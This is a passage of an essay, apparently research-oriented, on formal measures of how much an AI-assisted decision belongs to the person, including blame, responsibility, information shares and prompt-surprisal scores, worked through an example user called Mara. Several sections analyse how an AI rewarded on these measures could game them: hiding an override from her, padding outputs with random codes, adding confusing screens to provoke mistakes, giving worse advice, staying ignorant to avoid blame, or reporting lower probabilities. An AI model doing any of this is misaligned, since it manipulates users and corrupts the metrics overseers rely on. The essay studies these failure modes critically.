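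Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change what counts as a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and B's two voters are not causes of A's victory. If the model adds a third candidate who receives no votes, B's voters become causes under the original and updated definitions. Had eight of A's supporters switched to the new candidate, one of B's voters could have forced a tie by switching as well, so each of B's voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/9. Halpern's revision avoids this result but is still sensitive to added variables. In the burning forest, the match and the lightning are each only part of a cause, but each becomes a cause in its own right when the model adds variables for whether the match alone, the lightning alone or both together started the fire. Halpern regards this as a feature, since a modeller who includes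 the mechanism presumably cares about it.

Developers could fix the list of variables in advance instead of letting the AI choose them, which would stop it from adding a convenient one. But they would also have to anticipate every way the AI might take a decision away from Mara, because a method of control that has no variable gets no score.

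## Blame and what each party knew

The degree of responsibility can't distinguish ORDER from APPROVAL CLICK because it ignores what Mara knew when she acted. Measures of blame take beliefs into account.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected to bear, given its beliefs before it acted. To calculate it, take every situation the agent considered possible, work out how responsible its act would make it in each, and average the results using the agent's own probabilities:

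blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × responsibility in that situation).

Their example is a firing squad in which ten excellent marksmen all shoot. One rifle holds a live bullet, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But each of them thought there was one chance in ten that his shot would kill, so each has degree of blame 1/10. False beliefs would change their degrees of blame but not their degrees of responsibility. The marksman with the live bullet has blame 0 if he was sure he had a blank, and a marksman with a blank has blame 1 if he was sure his bullet was live.

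Suppose that when Mara clicked on the unread plan, she thought there was a 20% chance it would move her to another town. Her click causes a move only if the plan calls for one, so her degree of blame for the move is 0.2. In ORDER it is 1, because she knew what she was deciding. In WHIM it is 0, because it never occurred to her that her shoe could matter. These numbers fit the widely shared verdicts, whereas her degree of responsibility was 1 in all three cases.

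However, the 0.2 reflects how well Mara could predict the AI, and she did not influence its plan. If she had known the AI well enough to be 90% sure it would plan a move, the same careless click would score 0.9.

Because blame is an average of responsibility scores, it also has their faults. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If he would not have tried again, his degree of responsibility is 1. If his policy was to use the second chance whenever the water was still clean, it is 1/2, because saving the victim would require changing two of his actions. An assassin who knows his own policy can expect the lower score, so his blame falls too. An AI could likewise lower its blame for Mara's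 move by being ready to arrange it again if the first attempt failed. The paper proposes a measure that does not count an agent's own backup actions in its favour, which restores the assassin's score to 1. This measure also averages over all the causes of the outcome, using weights that the user has to choose.

### Discounting for cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness without using degrees of responsibility. They compare what the agent did with something else it could have done. Let δ be how much likelier the agent's act made the outcome than the alternative would have, by the agent's own beliefs, or 0 if the alternative would have been no better. Then

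blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest figure counts.

The discount is meant for cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His δ is 1, but because the alternative was to die, his blameworthiness can be close to 0.

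To apply this to Mara, let N be 10. In APPROVAL CLICK, she could have read the plan and refused it if it was for a move. That would have taken her an evening, say a loss of 2 units, and cut the chance of a move from 20% to 0, so her blameworthiness is 0.2 × 8/10 = 0.16. Refusing the plan unread would have lost her everything else in it, say 6 units, which gives only 0.08, so her blameworthiness remains 0.16. The AI was 95% sure she would approve, and it could have drafted a plan for staying just as easily. In ORDER, suppose the AI could have refused to help without losing anything, but Mara would then have had a 70% chance of moving anyway.

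| Case | Chance of a move, given the act | Chance under the alternative | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVAL CLICK, Mara | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 |
| APPROVAL CLICK, AI | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| ORDER, Mara, if staying is free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ORDER, Mara, if staying is costly | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |
| ORDER, AI | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The measure assigns APPROVAL CLICK mostly to the AI and ORDER mostly to Mara, but the second result holds only if staying would have been easy for her. If staying meant another year next door to her former husband, an emotional burden of 8 units, her score falls to 0.2, below the AI's and barely above the score for her careless click. Lowering the score for people who had no easy alternative makes sense for blame but much less sense for authorship, because a strong reason to move doesn't make the decision any less Mara's.

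### Beckers's conditions for AI systems

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines beliefs with actual causation. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: the agent had control over its act. For an AI, it is enough that the act resulted from its program running correctly.
- Causation: the act caused the outcome. Beckers uses a rival to the Halpern-Pearl definition. The act must be a necessary part of a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, and some other act must not have led to the outcome by the same route.
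- Belief: the agent believed that some other act would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to be its cause.

The belief condition has two parts because either one alone gives bad results. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim, each certain that the other will fire. Neither thinks he is changing the victim's chances, so both have blameworthiness 0, and Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. Looking only at who is likely to be the cause is also a mistake. Suppose an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb, and he can flip a second switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, flipping it lowers the chance that he is the cause from 60% to 40%. An AI that only minimized its chance of causing harm would flip the switch, even though this guarantees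 the explosion.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which the act raised the chance of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raised the chance that the agent would be the cause. Beckers leaves the value of α open, and in some cases the degree is simply α. If Mara knows about the override in STANDING OVERRIDE, her decision can't change the chance of a move, so her degree of responsibility is α. If she doesn't know about it, her degree is 1 + α. Her degree of blameworthiness is 0 if she knows and 1 if she doesn't. On both measures, the AI can raise Mara's score by hiding the override from her.

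### Dividing blame within a team

Individual blame can also almost disappear in large groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss a hundred fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each has blameworthiness close to 0, even though together they empty the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group first, based on how much the fishermen could have lowered the risk by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been. They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, the averaging rule that Mu and Najib also use. If the fishermen are all alike and could easily have agreed on a quota, each gets about 1/100.

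These shares still depend on beliefs. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted passed. One member who voted no has a blameworthiness of 0.073. If she had believed that social pressure on her colleagues was less effective, the group's blame would have fallen from 0.390 to 0.317, but hers would have risen to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more.

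Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, say that Shapley-value methods put too much blame on whoever contributes most to a task. This is only partly right, because Friedenberg and Halpern divide blame by each agent's power to prevent the outcome, and an agent can do most of the work without much of that power. In ORDER, the AI does nearly everything, but it would get little blame if Mara could easily have hired her own van. In practice, though, the party that makes most of the decisions often also had the most chances to prevent a mistake.

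In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) simulated an agent that could override a partner's mistakes. Under the Shapley value, the agent's blame was not lowest when it understood its partner correctly and performed at its best. They also prove that no method can meet all four of these requirements: distribute all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to agents who make no difference, and never blame an agent more for performing better. Their own method meets a weaker version of the last requirement but leaves some blame unassigned. In a test with four agents, it assigned less total blame as the task required more of them to coordinate.

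Qi and colleagues assign responsibility differently, for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They call an error avoidable if a person working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if not. They hold the AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism responsible for all avoidable errors and for inevitable errors the AI didn't flag. They hold the person responsible for inevitable errors the AI did flag. Flagging the other inevitable errors would not have prevented them, but Qi and colleagues judge the AI by what it ought to have considered, including the possibility that a person could help.

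A test of this on chest X-rays used a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one as a stand-in for the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. The AI and its designers were therefore responsible for 156 errors and the stand-in doctor for the other 2.

The AI could reduce its count to zero by flagging every image. In this simulation, that would even improve accuracy, because the stronger classifier would correct all 73 avoidable errors. But a real doctor who received thousands of flags might start approving the AI's suggestions without looking, much as Mara does. She would then be responsible for every error she would also have made alone, even though the AI was in effect making the decisions.

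### Can blame measure authorship?

The argument for using blame as a measure of authorship goes roughly as follows.

1. An outcome is someone's doing to the extent that they caused it and understood what they were bringing about.
2. A degree of blame measures how far both of these are true.
3. A measure that works for bad outcomes also works for good ones.
4. Therefore, a degree of blame measures authorship.

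Accidents are the obvious difficulty for premise 1. Chockler and Halpern consider a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child has degree of responsibility 1 and, if he had no idea what could happen, degree of blame 0. Yet the death was still, in an ordinary sense, the child's doing. One could reply that an AI's objective only has to protect the kind of authorship people care about. WHIM supports this, since Mara loses nothing if her shoe stops mattering.

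SHORTLIST is harder to explain away. Mara knows which town she is picking, and her choice decides between the two, so her blameworthiness for ending up in that town is 1. If the AI thought she was equally likely to pick either town, its blameworthiness is 0.5. She gets twice the AI's score even though the AI drew up the list. Like the degree of responsibility, premise 1 doesn't account for how many options there were.

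Premise 2 is false because a marksman with a blank can have a degree of blame of 1 for a death he didn't cause. Adding a causal condition like Beckers's fixes this. Making N very large removes the cost discount.

Premise 3 has a deeper problem. If Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, his blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1, but nobody would give him credit for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define praiseworthiness separately. They compare the act only with a default, such as doing nothing, and require that the agent intended the outcome. Cost now works in the other direction, because people deserve more praise for doing something difficult. (Their formula can exceed 1, which they were trying to prevent. If an act raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 and costs 2 units more than the default on a scale of 10, it can score 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1.)

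In the version of ORDER where staying is the default and would have cost Mara 8 units, her blameworthiness is 0.2 if the move is a bad outcome, and her praiseworthiness is 1 if it is a good one. Her decision and beliefs are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how both numbers could measure her authorship. Beckers's degree of responsibility avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad.

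### The incentive to stay ignorant

An AI that wants to avoid blame may also have a reason not to find things out. Suppose its developers give it 1 point for completing Mara's move and subtract 10 times its blame for leaving her without a medical treatment she needs. The AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the new town doesn't offer the treatment, and it can check without losing points. If it checks, it goes ahead 95% of the time and cancels otherwise, so it averages 0.95 points.

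The AI's better choice depends on when the developers apply the penalty. If they apply it to every move, an unchecked move has blame 0.05 and scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the AI checks. But people usually assign blame only after something has gone wrong. If the developers do the same, the AI loses the 0.5 points only one time in twenty and averages 0.975, so it does better by not checking. The low probability of harm then counts twice, because it makes the penalty both smaller and rarer.

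Penalising every risky act removes this incentive, but it requires developers to know what the AI really believes. If they rely on the probabilities it reports, training could teach it to report lower ones.

The standard fix is to judge agents by what they should have known. For a driver who thought he was safe after several beers, or a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had. If the AI should have checked, its blame is 1 instead of 0.05 when the treatment turns out to be missing. Not checking then averages 0.5 points even if the penalty applies only after harm, so the AI checks.

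Somebody then has to decide what each party should have known, and the AI can exploit that decision. If Mara should have read the plan, her blameworthiness in APPROVAL CLICK rises from 0.16 to 0.8. An AI could raise her score this way by sending her three hundred pages she will never read, without giving her any more say over what they contain.

Setting a standard for the AI is also difficult. It can look up far more than a doctor can, with almost no effort, so a strict standard might require it to search Mara's medical records and private messages before helping her move. The more it learned about her, the easier it would be for it to act on its own idea of what she wants, as in MIND READING, instead of asking her.

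## The share of information a person contributes

Measures of responsibility and blame went wrong in SHORTLIST because they ignore how many options each party had. Information theory counts options directly and can express a contribution as a percentage. It requires knowing how often things happen, but not what anyone believed.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If the variable's possible values have probabilities p, its entropy is

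H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because heads is usually the right guess, and a two-headed coin has none. A choice among 64 equally likely towns has 6 bits, since six fair flips also have 64 possible results.

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result. If she is always truthful, her report removes all of your uncertainty, which is one bit. If she misreports one flip in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so her report carries 0.53 bits.

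### What the automation leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of an action as

H(action, given the automation) / H(action).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the automated part observed, concluded and selected. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so this uncertainty must come from the person. The share is 1 if the automation reveals nothing about the action and 0 if it fully determines it.

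Suppose an AI advises Mara on many separate decisions about whether to move. It recommends moving half the time and staying half the time, and she reverses its recommendation at random in 10% of cases. She still moves half the time, so the result carries 1 bit of information. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the result with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The recommendation accounts for the other 0.53 bits, and Mara's share is 0.47 out of 1, or 47%.

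Now suppose she checks every recommendation carefully against her savings, her job and her family's wishes, and agrees each time. Her share is 0, the same as if she had approved everything unread, because the recommendation predicts the result perfectly. Her share would also be 0 if she did the opposite of every recommendation, because that is just as predictable. If she tossed a coin for each decision, her share could be 100%.

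The table shows the formula's results for the six test cases, assuming each wish, decision, plan and shoe is equally likely to go either way. In SHORTLIST, all towns are equally likely to appear, and Mara is equally likely to pick either of the two she sees.

| Case | Bits in the result | Bits left, given the AI's part | Mara's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDER | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| APPROVAL CLICK | 1 | 0 | 0% |
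| STANDING OVERRIDE | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| MIND READING | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| WHIM | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| SHORTLIST | 6 | 1 | 17% |

This measure improves on the degree of responsibility because it separates ORDER from APPROVAL CLICK and gives Mara only a small share of SHORTLIST. But it also gives her full credit for WHIM. In STANDING OVERRIDE the move is certain, so there is no uncertainty to divide.

Two of the better results also hold only under specific assumptions. The 100% in ORDER requires the modeller to leave the AI's execution out of the AI's variables. If the modeller includes the AI's booking of the van, that booking reveals the result, and Mara's share falls to 0. The 17% in SHORTLIST requires her taste to be unpredictable. If she ranks the towns the same way every time, each list determines her pick, and her share is again 0.

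### Low shares for people with the final say

Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator can always overrule it. In the model, the weapon and the operator each have a sensitivity, which measures how well they tell targets from non-targets. It is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a non-target.

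If the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, an operator who makes the best use of its advice has a share below 20%. At more than three times, the share is close to 0. Her share does not depend on whether she must authorise each attack or can only abort it, because the flow of information is the same. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes much.

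The operator's share rises if she and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because she then has reason to overrule even a very accurate system. With a weapon three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when her threshold for attacking differs more than tenfold from the designers'.

A low share means that the operator's decisions rarely depart from what the automation would predict, but she may still have been able to stop an attack. This matters a great deal for an authorship measure, because someone who would refuse a bad order but never receives one also has a share of 0.

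### Tests in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model on 90 students in two experiments. The students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items based on the length of a rectangle on a screen. Rectangles for defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those for intact items. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two systems, and the first 50 were for practice.

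In the first experiment, 60 students used both a weak system and an accurate one. Their sensitivity was either low or high, depending on how much the lengths overlapped. In the second, 30 students with low sensitivity used two accurate systems. One of these systems weighted mistakes very differently than the students did, and it caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the good items.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
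|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.3, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. The students also judged their own contributions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.94 between their ratings and the measured shares. But predicted and measured shares can be highly correlated and still differ in size. In both experiments, when students with low sensitivity used an accurate system with the same priorities, their measured share was more than thirty points above the prediction.

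Those students overestimated their own ability. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light. Much of their extra share was therefore error. These real data show the same effect as the random Mara's 47%, where a person gets a larger share by making the result worse.

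### Single events and changing conditions

Entropy is an average over many cases, so it can't measure how much a person contributed to one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single decisions.

One method compares what a rational person would believe from the system's information alone, from the operator's information alone, and from both together. The operator's share is larger the further the combined estimate lies from the system's. In one example, a system flags an event as genuine. The probability that the event is genuine is 72% given the system's information alone, 1% given the operator's observation alone, and 8% given both. By a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the combined estimate is almost four times as far from the system's as from the operator's,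 so the operator's share of the information is 79%.

The other measure is of how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected value of her action with that of the best available action, on an exponential scale. In the example, she rejects the alert, which turns out to be genuine, and she loses 20 units. But rejecting it had an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for accepting it, so her decision gets the maximum score of 1. Accepting it would have scored almost 0, though that score depends on the size of the unit. If the unit were ten times as large, the gap between the two expected values would be 1.6 instead of 16, and accepting would score 0.2.

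The information measure gives the careful Mara more credit than entropy does. She gets 50% if her own evidence supports exactly the same estimate as the AI's, and 0% if she has no evidence of her own and approves the plan unread. However, someone has to know what evidence she had, and the measure does not account for whose goals the decision served.

Using entropy also means assuming that people and systems behave the same way throughout the measurement period. If their behavior changes, Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, instead use the strength of causal influence to model changing conditions. They find that automation must be very accurate to have much influence, and even then is unlikely to sway a person who is also accurate. Changes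 in the person's ability, such as from fatigue, can create what they call a "Responsibility Cliff". If Mara tires during the day, an assistant that leaves her in charge in the morning might be making most of her decisions by evening.

### How much of a text the prompt explains

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the result the person's input explains, rather than how much remains after accounting for the automation. This is the score that Amin and colleagues examined.

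A language model assigns a probability to every text. The text's self-information, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely text has more of it. Let I(y) be the surprisal of the finished text y, and I(y | x) its surprisal once the model has the person's prompt x. The human contribution is

(I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y).

If an article has 1,000 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 250 with it, the prompt explains 750 bits and the person's contribution is 75%.

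To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items each from collections of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Six language models then produced new versions from prompts that supplied more or less of each item. Scores generally fell as the prompts supplied less of the item, in all four collections and even when a different model did the scoring. Three annotators also chose the text with more human contribution from each of 1,500 pairs. Their choices agreed with the scores 96% of the time, but every pair had scores at least 0.1 apart, so this is little evidence of how well the score handles close cases.

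They also scored real conversations with ChatGPT. A user who pasted in a story and asked for a rewrite in the second person scored 93%. Another, who asked for a short description of an animal that was half elephant and half mouse, scored 16%. The second score seems low if the idea is what matters, since the whole text is about the user's animal.

Even when the person's prompt stays the same, the score falls if the model writes a longer text or samples its words more randomly. Xie and colleagues regard this as correct, because the prompt then determines a smaller part of the output. They also say that informational contribution should not be equated with creativity or originality.

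When a text's prompt is unknown, the person's contribution can be estimated as the smallest one that could plausibly have produced the text. This estimate agreed with the annotators on 93% of pairs. It also distinguished human text from AI text, scoring between 0.96 and 0.99 on four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The two approaches can give completely different results for Mara's decisions. When she reverses recommendations at random, knowing whether she reversed one doesn't help predict whether she moved, so her input explains 0% of the result, although her ResQu share is 47%. When she checks carefully and always agrees, her own verdict predicts the result perfectly and explains 100% of it, although her ResQu share is 0. Neither formula can divide information that she and the AI both hold. Douer and Meyer's formula attributes it to the AI, while Xie and colleagues' formula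 attributes it to her.

### Can the measures exclude noise?

Both approaches credit a person for making a result hard or easy to predict, and neither considers why she acted as she did. One reply is that a single run of decisions is too narrow a test. If the AI sometimes makes mistakes, a careful Mara will sometimes disagree with it, so her share will be positive over enough situations.

The ResQu share is a limited measure of how carefully a person checks an AI's recommendations. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and she corrects every mistake, her share is 47%, the same as if she had reversed 10% of the recommendations at random. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, her share drops to 8%, even though she is just as careful.

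A stronger version would plant errors in the recommendations. With half of them wrong, Mara's share would be 100% if she corrected every error and 0% if she approved everything unread. If she decided at random, her share would still be 47%.

To remove her credit, the measure would have to count only input tied to her goals. The recommendation leaves some uncertainty, and the measure could count only the part that her wishes explain. The random Mara then gets 0, as does the Mara of WHIM if her shoes have nothing to do with what she wants. Combined with planted errors, this gives the right answer in all of these examples. But it requires knowing what she wants, and collecting the data would require giving her bad advice on purpose.

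Researchers who study writing have tried less demanding versions of this measure. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes how Kim and colleagues break a task's goals into checkable requirements, then trace each one through the conversation to the person or the model. This comes close to counting input tied to goals, but it requires the full transcript.

Sharma and colleagues need only the finished document and a description of the task, such as a news article and its headline. They count what a person adds beyond the text a model would have produced from the description alone.

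1. A model writes its own article from the headline, to serve as a baseline.
2. The model reduces both articles to lists of facts, which strips out most of the style.
3. It rewrites each article from its list, and the method measures how surprising the rewrites are, given only the headline.
4. It removes facts and repeats the comparison until the person's article is no more surprising than the baseline. The score is the fraction of facts removed by then.

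In a test on 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for articles people wrote and 0 for articles the model wrote. Human articles kept the same pattern of surprisal after a model translated them into German or Korean and back, so a person who uses AI only to improve her English should still get credit for her work. Text from a different model, or AI text disguised with a paraphrasing tool, looked somewhat more original than the baseline but less original than human work.

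The method still measures surprise. School essays scored lower than news articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to students using fewer little-known facts. Like the careful Mara who agrees with the AI, a student who works out a common argument for herself contributes nothing by this standard if the model would have made the same argument. She might score higher if she invented a statistic, because the method doesn't check whether facts are true.

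### Padding, noise and worse advice

Xie and colleagues tried to raise their own score by adding either "Always choose words you rarely use" or "Mimic human writing" to the prompt. Neither instruction had much effect. They change the style of the output without giving the model any new content to copy.

Amin and colleagues tested the measure with a trivial instruction that asked the model to include eight worthless random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. Across seven models and 300 news items, this raised the average score by 13 to 27 points, depending on the model. A random code is nearly impossible to predict without the prompt and nearly certain with it, so the measure credits almost all of it to the person.

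They prove that the score of a text is an average of the scores of its parts, weighted by surprisal. Suppose the body of an article accounts for 80% of the surprisal and scores 0.40, and a line of codes accounts for 20% and scores 0.95. The whole text then scores

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

The codes added 11 points to the score without changing the article. Adding them to a polished human draft does not raise the score, because the draft already scores about as high as the codes do. Padding therefore helps most when the person contributed least. Adding eight codes to articles also raised the estimate that works without a prompt, from 0.36 to 0.68 on average.

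An AI rewarded for this score could ask Mara to type in a reference number and then repeat it throughout her moving plan. Amin and colleagues point out that filtering out codes would not solve the problem, because names, quotations and real measurements earn credit in the same way.

An AI could also inflate Douer and Meyer's share by amplifying noise in a person's choices. Suppose the AI maximizes the earlier objective, value to Mara plus λ times her authorship, with her ResQu share as the authorship term. Its recommendations are always right, and following one is worth 10 to her, while reversing one is worth −10. The AI could add a confusing confirmation screen that makes her accidentally reverse a recommendation with probability p. Each decision is then worth 10 − 20p on average, and her share is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

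With λ = 5, the AI does best when she makes such a mistake about once in every 17 decisions. A smaller λ lowers the best error rate, but never to zero, because the first few mistakes add a lot of entropy and do very little harm. Any positive weight on her share therefore gives the AI a reason to confuse her a little.

The formula credits the person with everything that the recorded automation doesn't explain, so the AI's own noise can also raise her share. If a software fault reverses one instruction in ten and nobody records it, the formula credits Mara with 47% of the information because of the fault.

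The AI could also raise the person's share by giving worse advice. For the students with low sensitivity, replacing the accurate system with the weak one raised their predicted share from 12% to 69% but lowered the best sensitivity they could reach with the system's help from 2.3 to 1.3. An accurate system with the wrong priorities about which mistakes to avoid had nearly the same effect, with a share of 73% and a best sensitivity of 1.4. Rewarding an AI for the human's share would therefore reward it for being less accurate or for having the wrong priorities.

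## Whether the outcome depended on the person's choice

Douer and Meyer's formula gives no credit to a Mara who checks every recommendation and agrees each time. A simpler proposal ignores how often she agrees and asks what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Choice dependence is the degree to which the outcome would have changed. For a move, it is

P(she moves, if she chooses to move) − P(she moves, if she chooses to stay).

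Both probabilities come from intervening on her choice in the causal model and letting everything else, including the AI, respond as it would.

Suppose the AI moves her 95% of the time when she chooses to move and 35% of the time when she chooses to stay. Her choice dependence is then 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. In ORDER it is 1. The careful Mara also scores 1 if the AI would have accepted a refusal.

Choice dependence is 0 in STANDING OVERRIDE. The degree of responsibility could be 0, 1/2 or 1, partly because a modeller may imagine Mara deciding to stay while the override fails to fire. Choice dependence doesn't allow this, since the override would in fact fire. A single answer is an advantage only if it is right, and a famous argument in philosophy suggests that 0 is wrong.

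### Frankfurt's silent intervener

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle, then accepted by almost all philosophers, that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. He starts with three men, all called Jones, who each decide to do something for their own reasons. Someone then threatens each man with a terrible penalty unless he does it.

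- A stubborn Jones ignores the threat, as he would have if he had decided on something else. He is responsible, but he also had alternatives, so he is no counterexample.
- A terrified Jones forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. He is not responsible for the act, because his decision played no part in producing it. (Mara's decision is just as idle in MIND READING.)
- A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts solely on his original reasons. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible.

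One could object that the reasonable Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and watches for signs of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide not to do it, Black would make him decide to do it, using a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his brain. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes.

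1. Jones could not have avoided the act, because Black would have made him do it.
2. Black did nothing, so Jones acted for the same reasons, and in the same way, as he would have if Black had not been there.
3. Without Black, Jones would have been responsible.
4. A fact that plays no part in explaining why someone acted has no bearing on his responsibility for acting.
5. Therefore, Jones is responsible for an act he could not have avoided.

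We can infer authorship from responsibility only if we also assume that someone who knowingly acts on his own reasons and is fully responsible for the act is its author. That assumption seems fair here, since Black contributed nothing. Yet Frankfurt says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." Jones controls only whether he performs it on his own or because of Black. The act therefore seems to be entirely his, even though its choice dependence is 0.

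Frankfurt adds that a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve just as well, which brings the example close to STANDING OVERRIDE. But Black would change Jones's decision, whereas Mara's AI would leave her decision alone and reverse its result. Her case is closer to one of John Locke's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses. A man wakes up in a locked room with someone he longs to see, and he gladly stays. He could not have left, and it is unclear whether he is responsible for staying. He is responsible for deciding to stay, but he could have decided otherwise.

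By the same reasoning, Mara is the author of her decision, but whether she is also the author of the move remains open. Hers would be a full Frankfurt case only if the AI were prepared to intervene in the decision itself. For example, it might read her messages for signs that she was leaning towards staying, and keep ready an argument that was sure to change her mind.

Frankfurt's replacement principle is that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. Suppose Mara discovers the override, still wants to stay, and moves because resisting is pointless. The equation for the move is still M = 1, and her choice dependence is still 0. But on Frankfurt's principle, she is responsible for the move in the original version and not in this one. A measure based only on the equation for M therefore cannot distinguish the two versions.

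### Replies to Frankfurt

After more than fifty years of argument, philosophers have reached little consensus. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's stories should not change the minds of people who start from the commonsense principle. Its author, a compatibilist, still agrees with Frankfurt that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

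One objection to Frankfurt's stories is that they are too strange to show anything about ordinary responsibility. His defenders answer with the example of a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. Sally, the student, steers right, but if she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have steered right for her. An AI that carries out people's decisions and can also block them is in much the same position as the instructor, so the objection is weak here.

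Other philosophers say that Jones could have done otherwise because he kept his general ability to choose. In the same sense, a man stranded miles from any car can still drive. This reply may save the principle, but a measure of authorship based on general ability would not work. Mara's score would never fall, because she has the general ability to stay where she is even if the AI has blocked every actual way of doing so.

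A subtler reply is that Jones could not have avoided the act, but he could have avoided doing it on his own. Philosophers call this small alternative a flicker of freedom. In STANDING OVERRIDE, redefining the outcome from "Mara moves" to "Mara moves by her own decision" raises her choice dependence from 0 to 1. Critics object that Jones does nothing himself in the alternative, because Black controls him. Mara's alternative is little better, because she would still move, but without wanting to.

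The most influential reply is a dilemma about the sign that Black watches for. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something settled the decision before he made it, and philosophers who think responsibility requires an undetermined choice will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still decide otherwise without Black intervening.

Derk Pereboom tries to avoid the dilemma with the case of Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, but if one did, a device in his brain would force him to cheat. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats without the device acting. Nothing determined his choice in advance, yet he could not have chosen otherwise. Critics dispute this case too.

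The dilemma matters less for a measure that comes in degrees, because the challenge to choice dependence works even if Black's override sometimes fails. Suppose the override works on 99 occasions out of 100. Mara could then have stayed, so the commonsense principle allows that she is responsible, but her choice dependence is only 0.01. Anyone convinced by Frankfurt's story will find it just as odd that her authorship drops from 1 to 0.01 because of an override she never encountered.

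### A standing power to interfere

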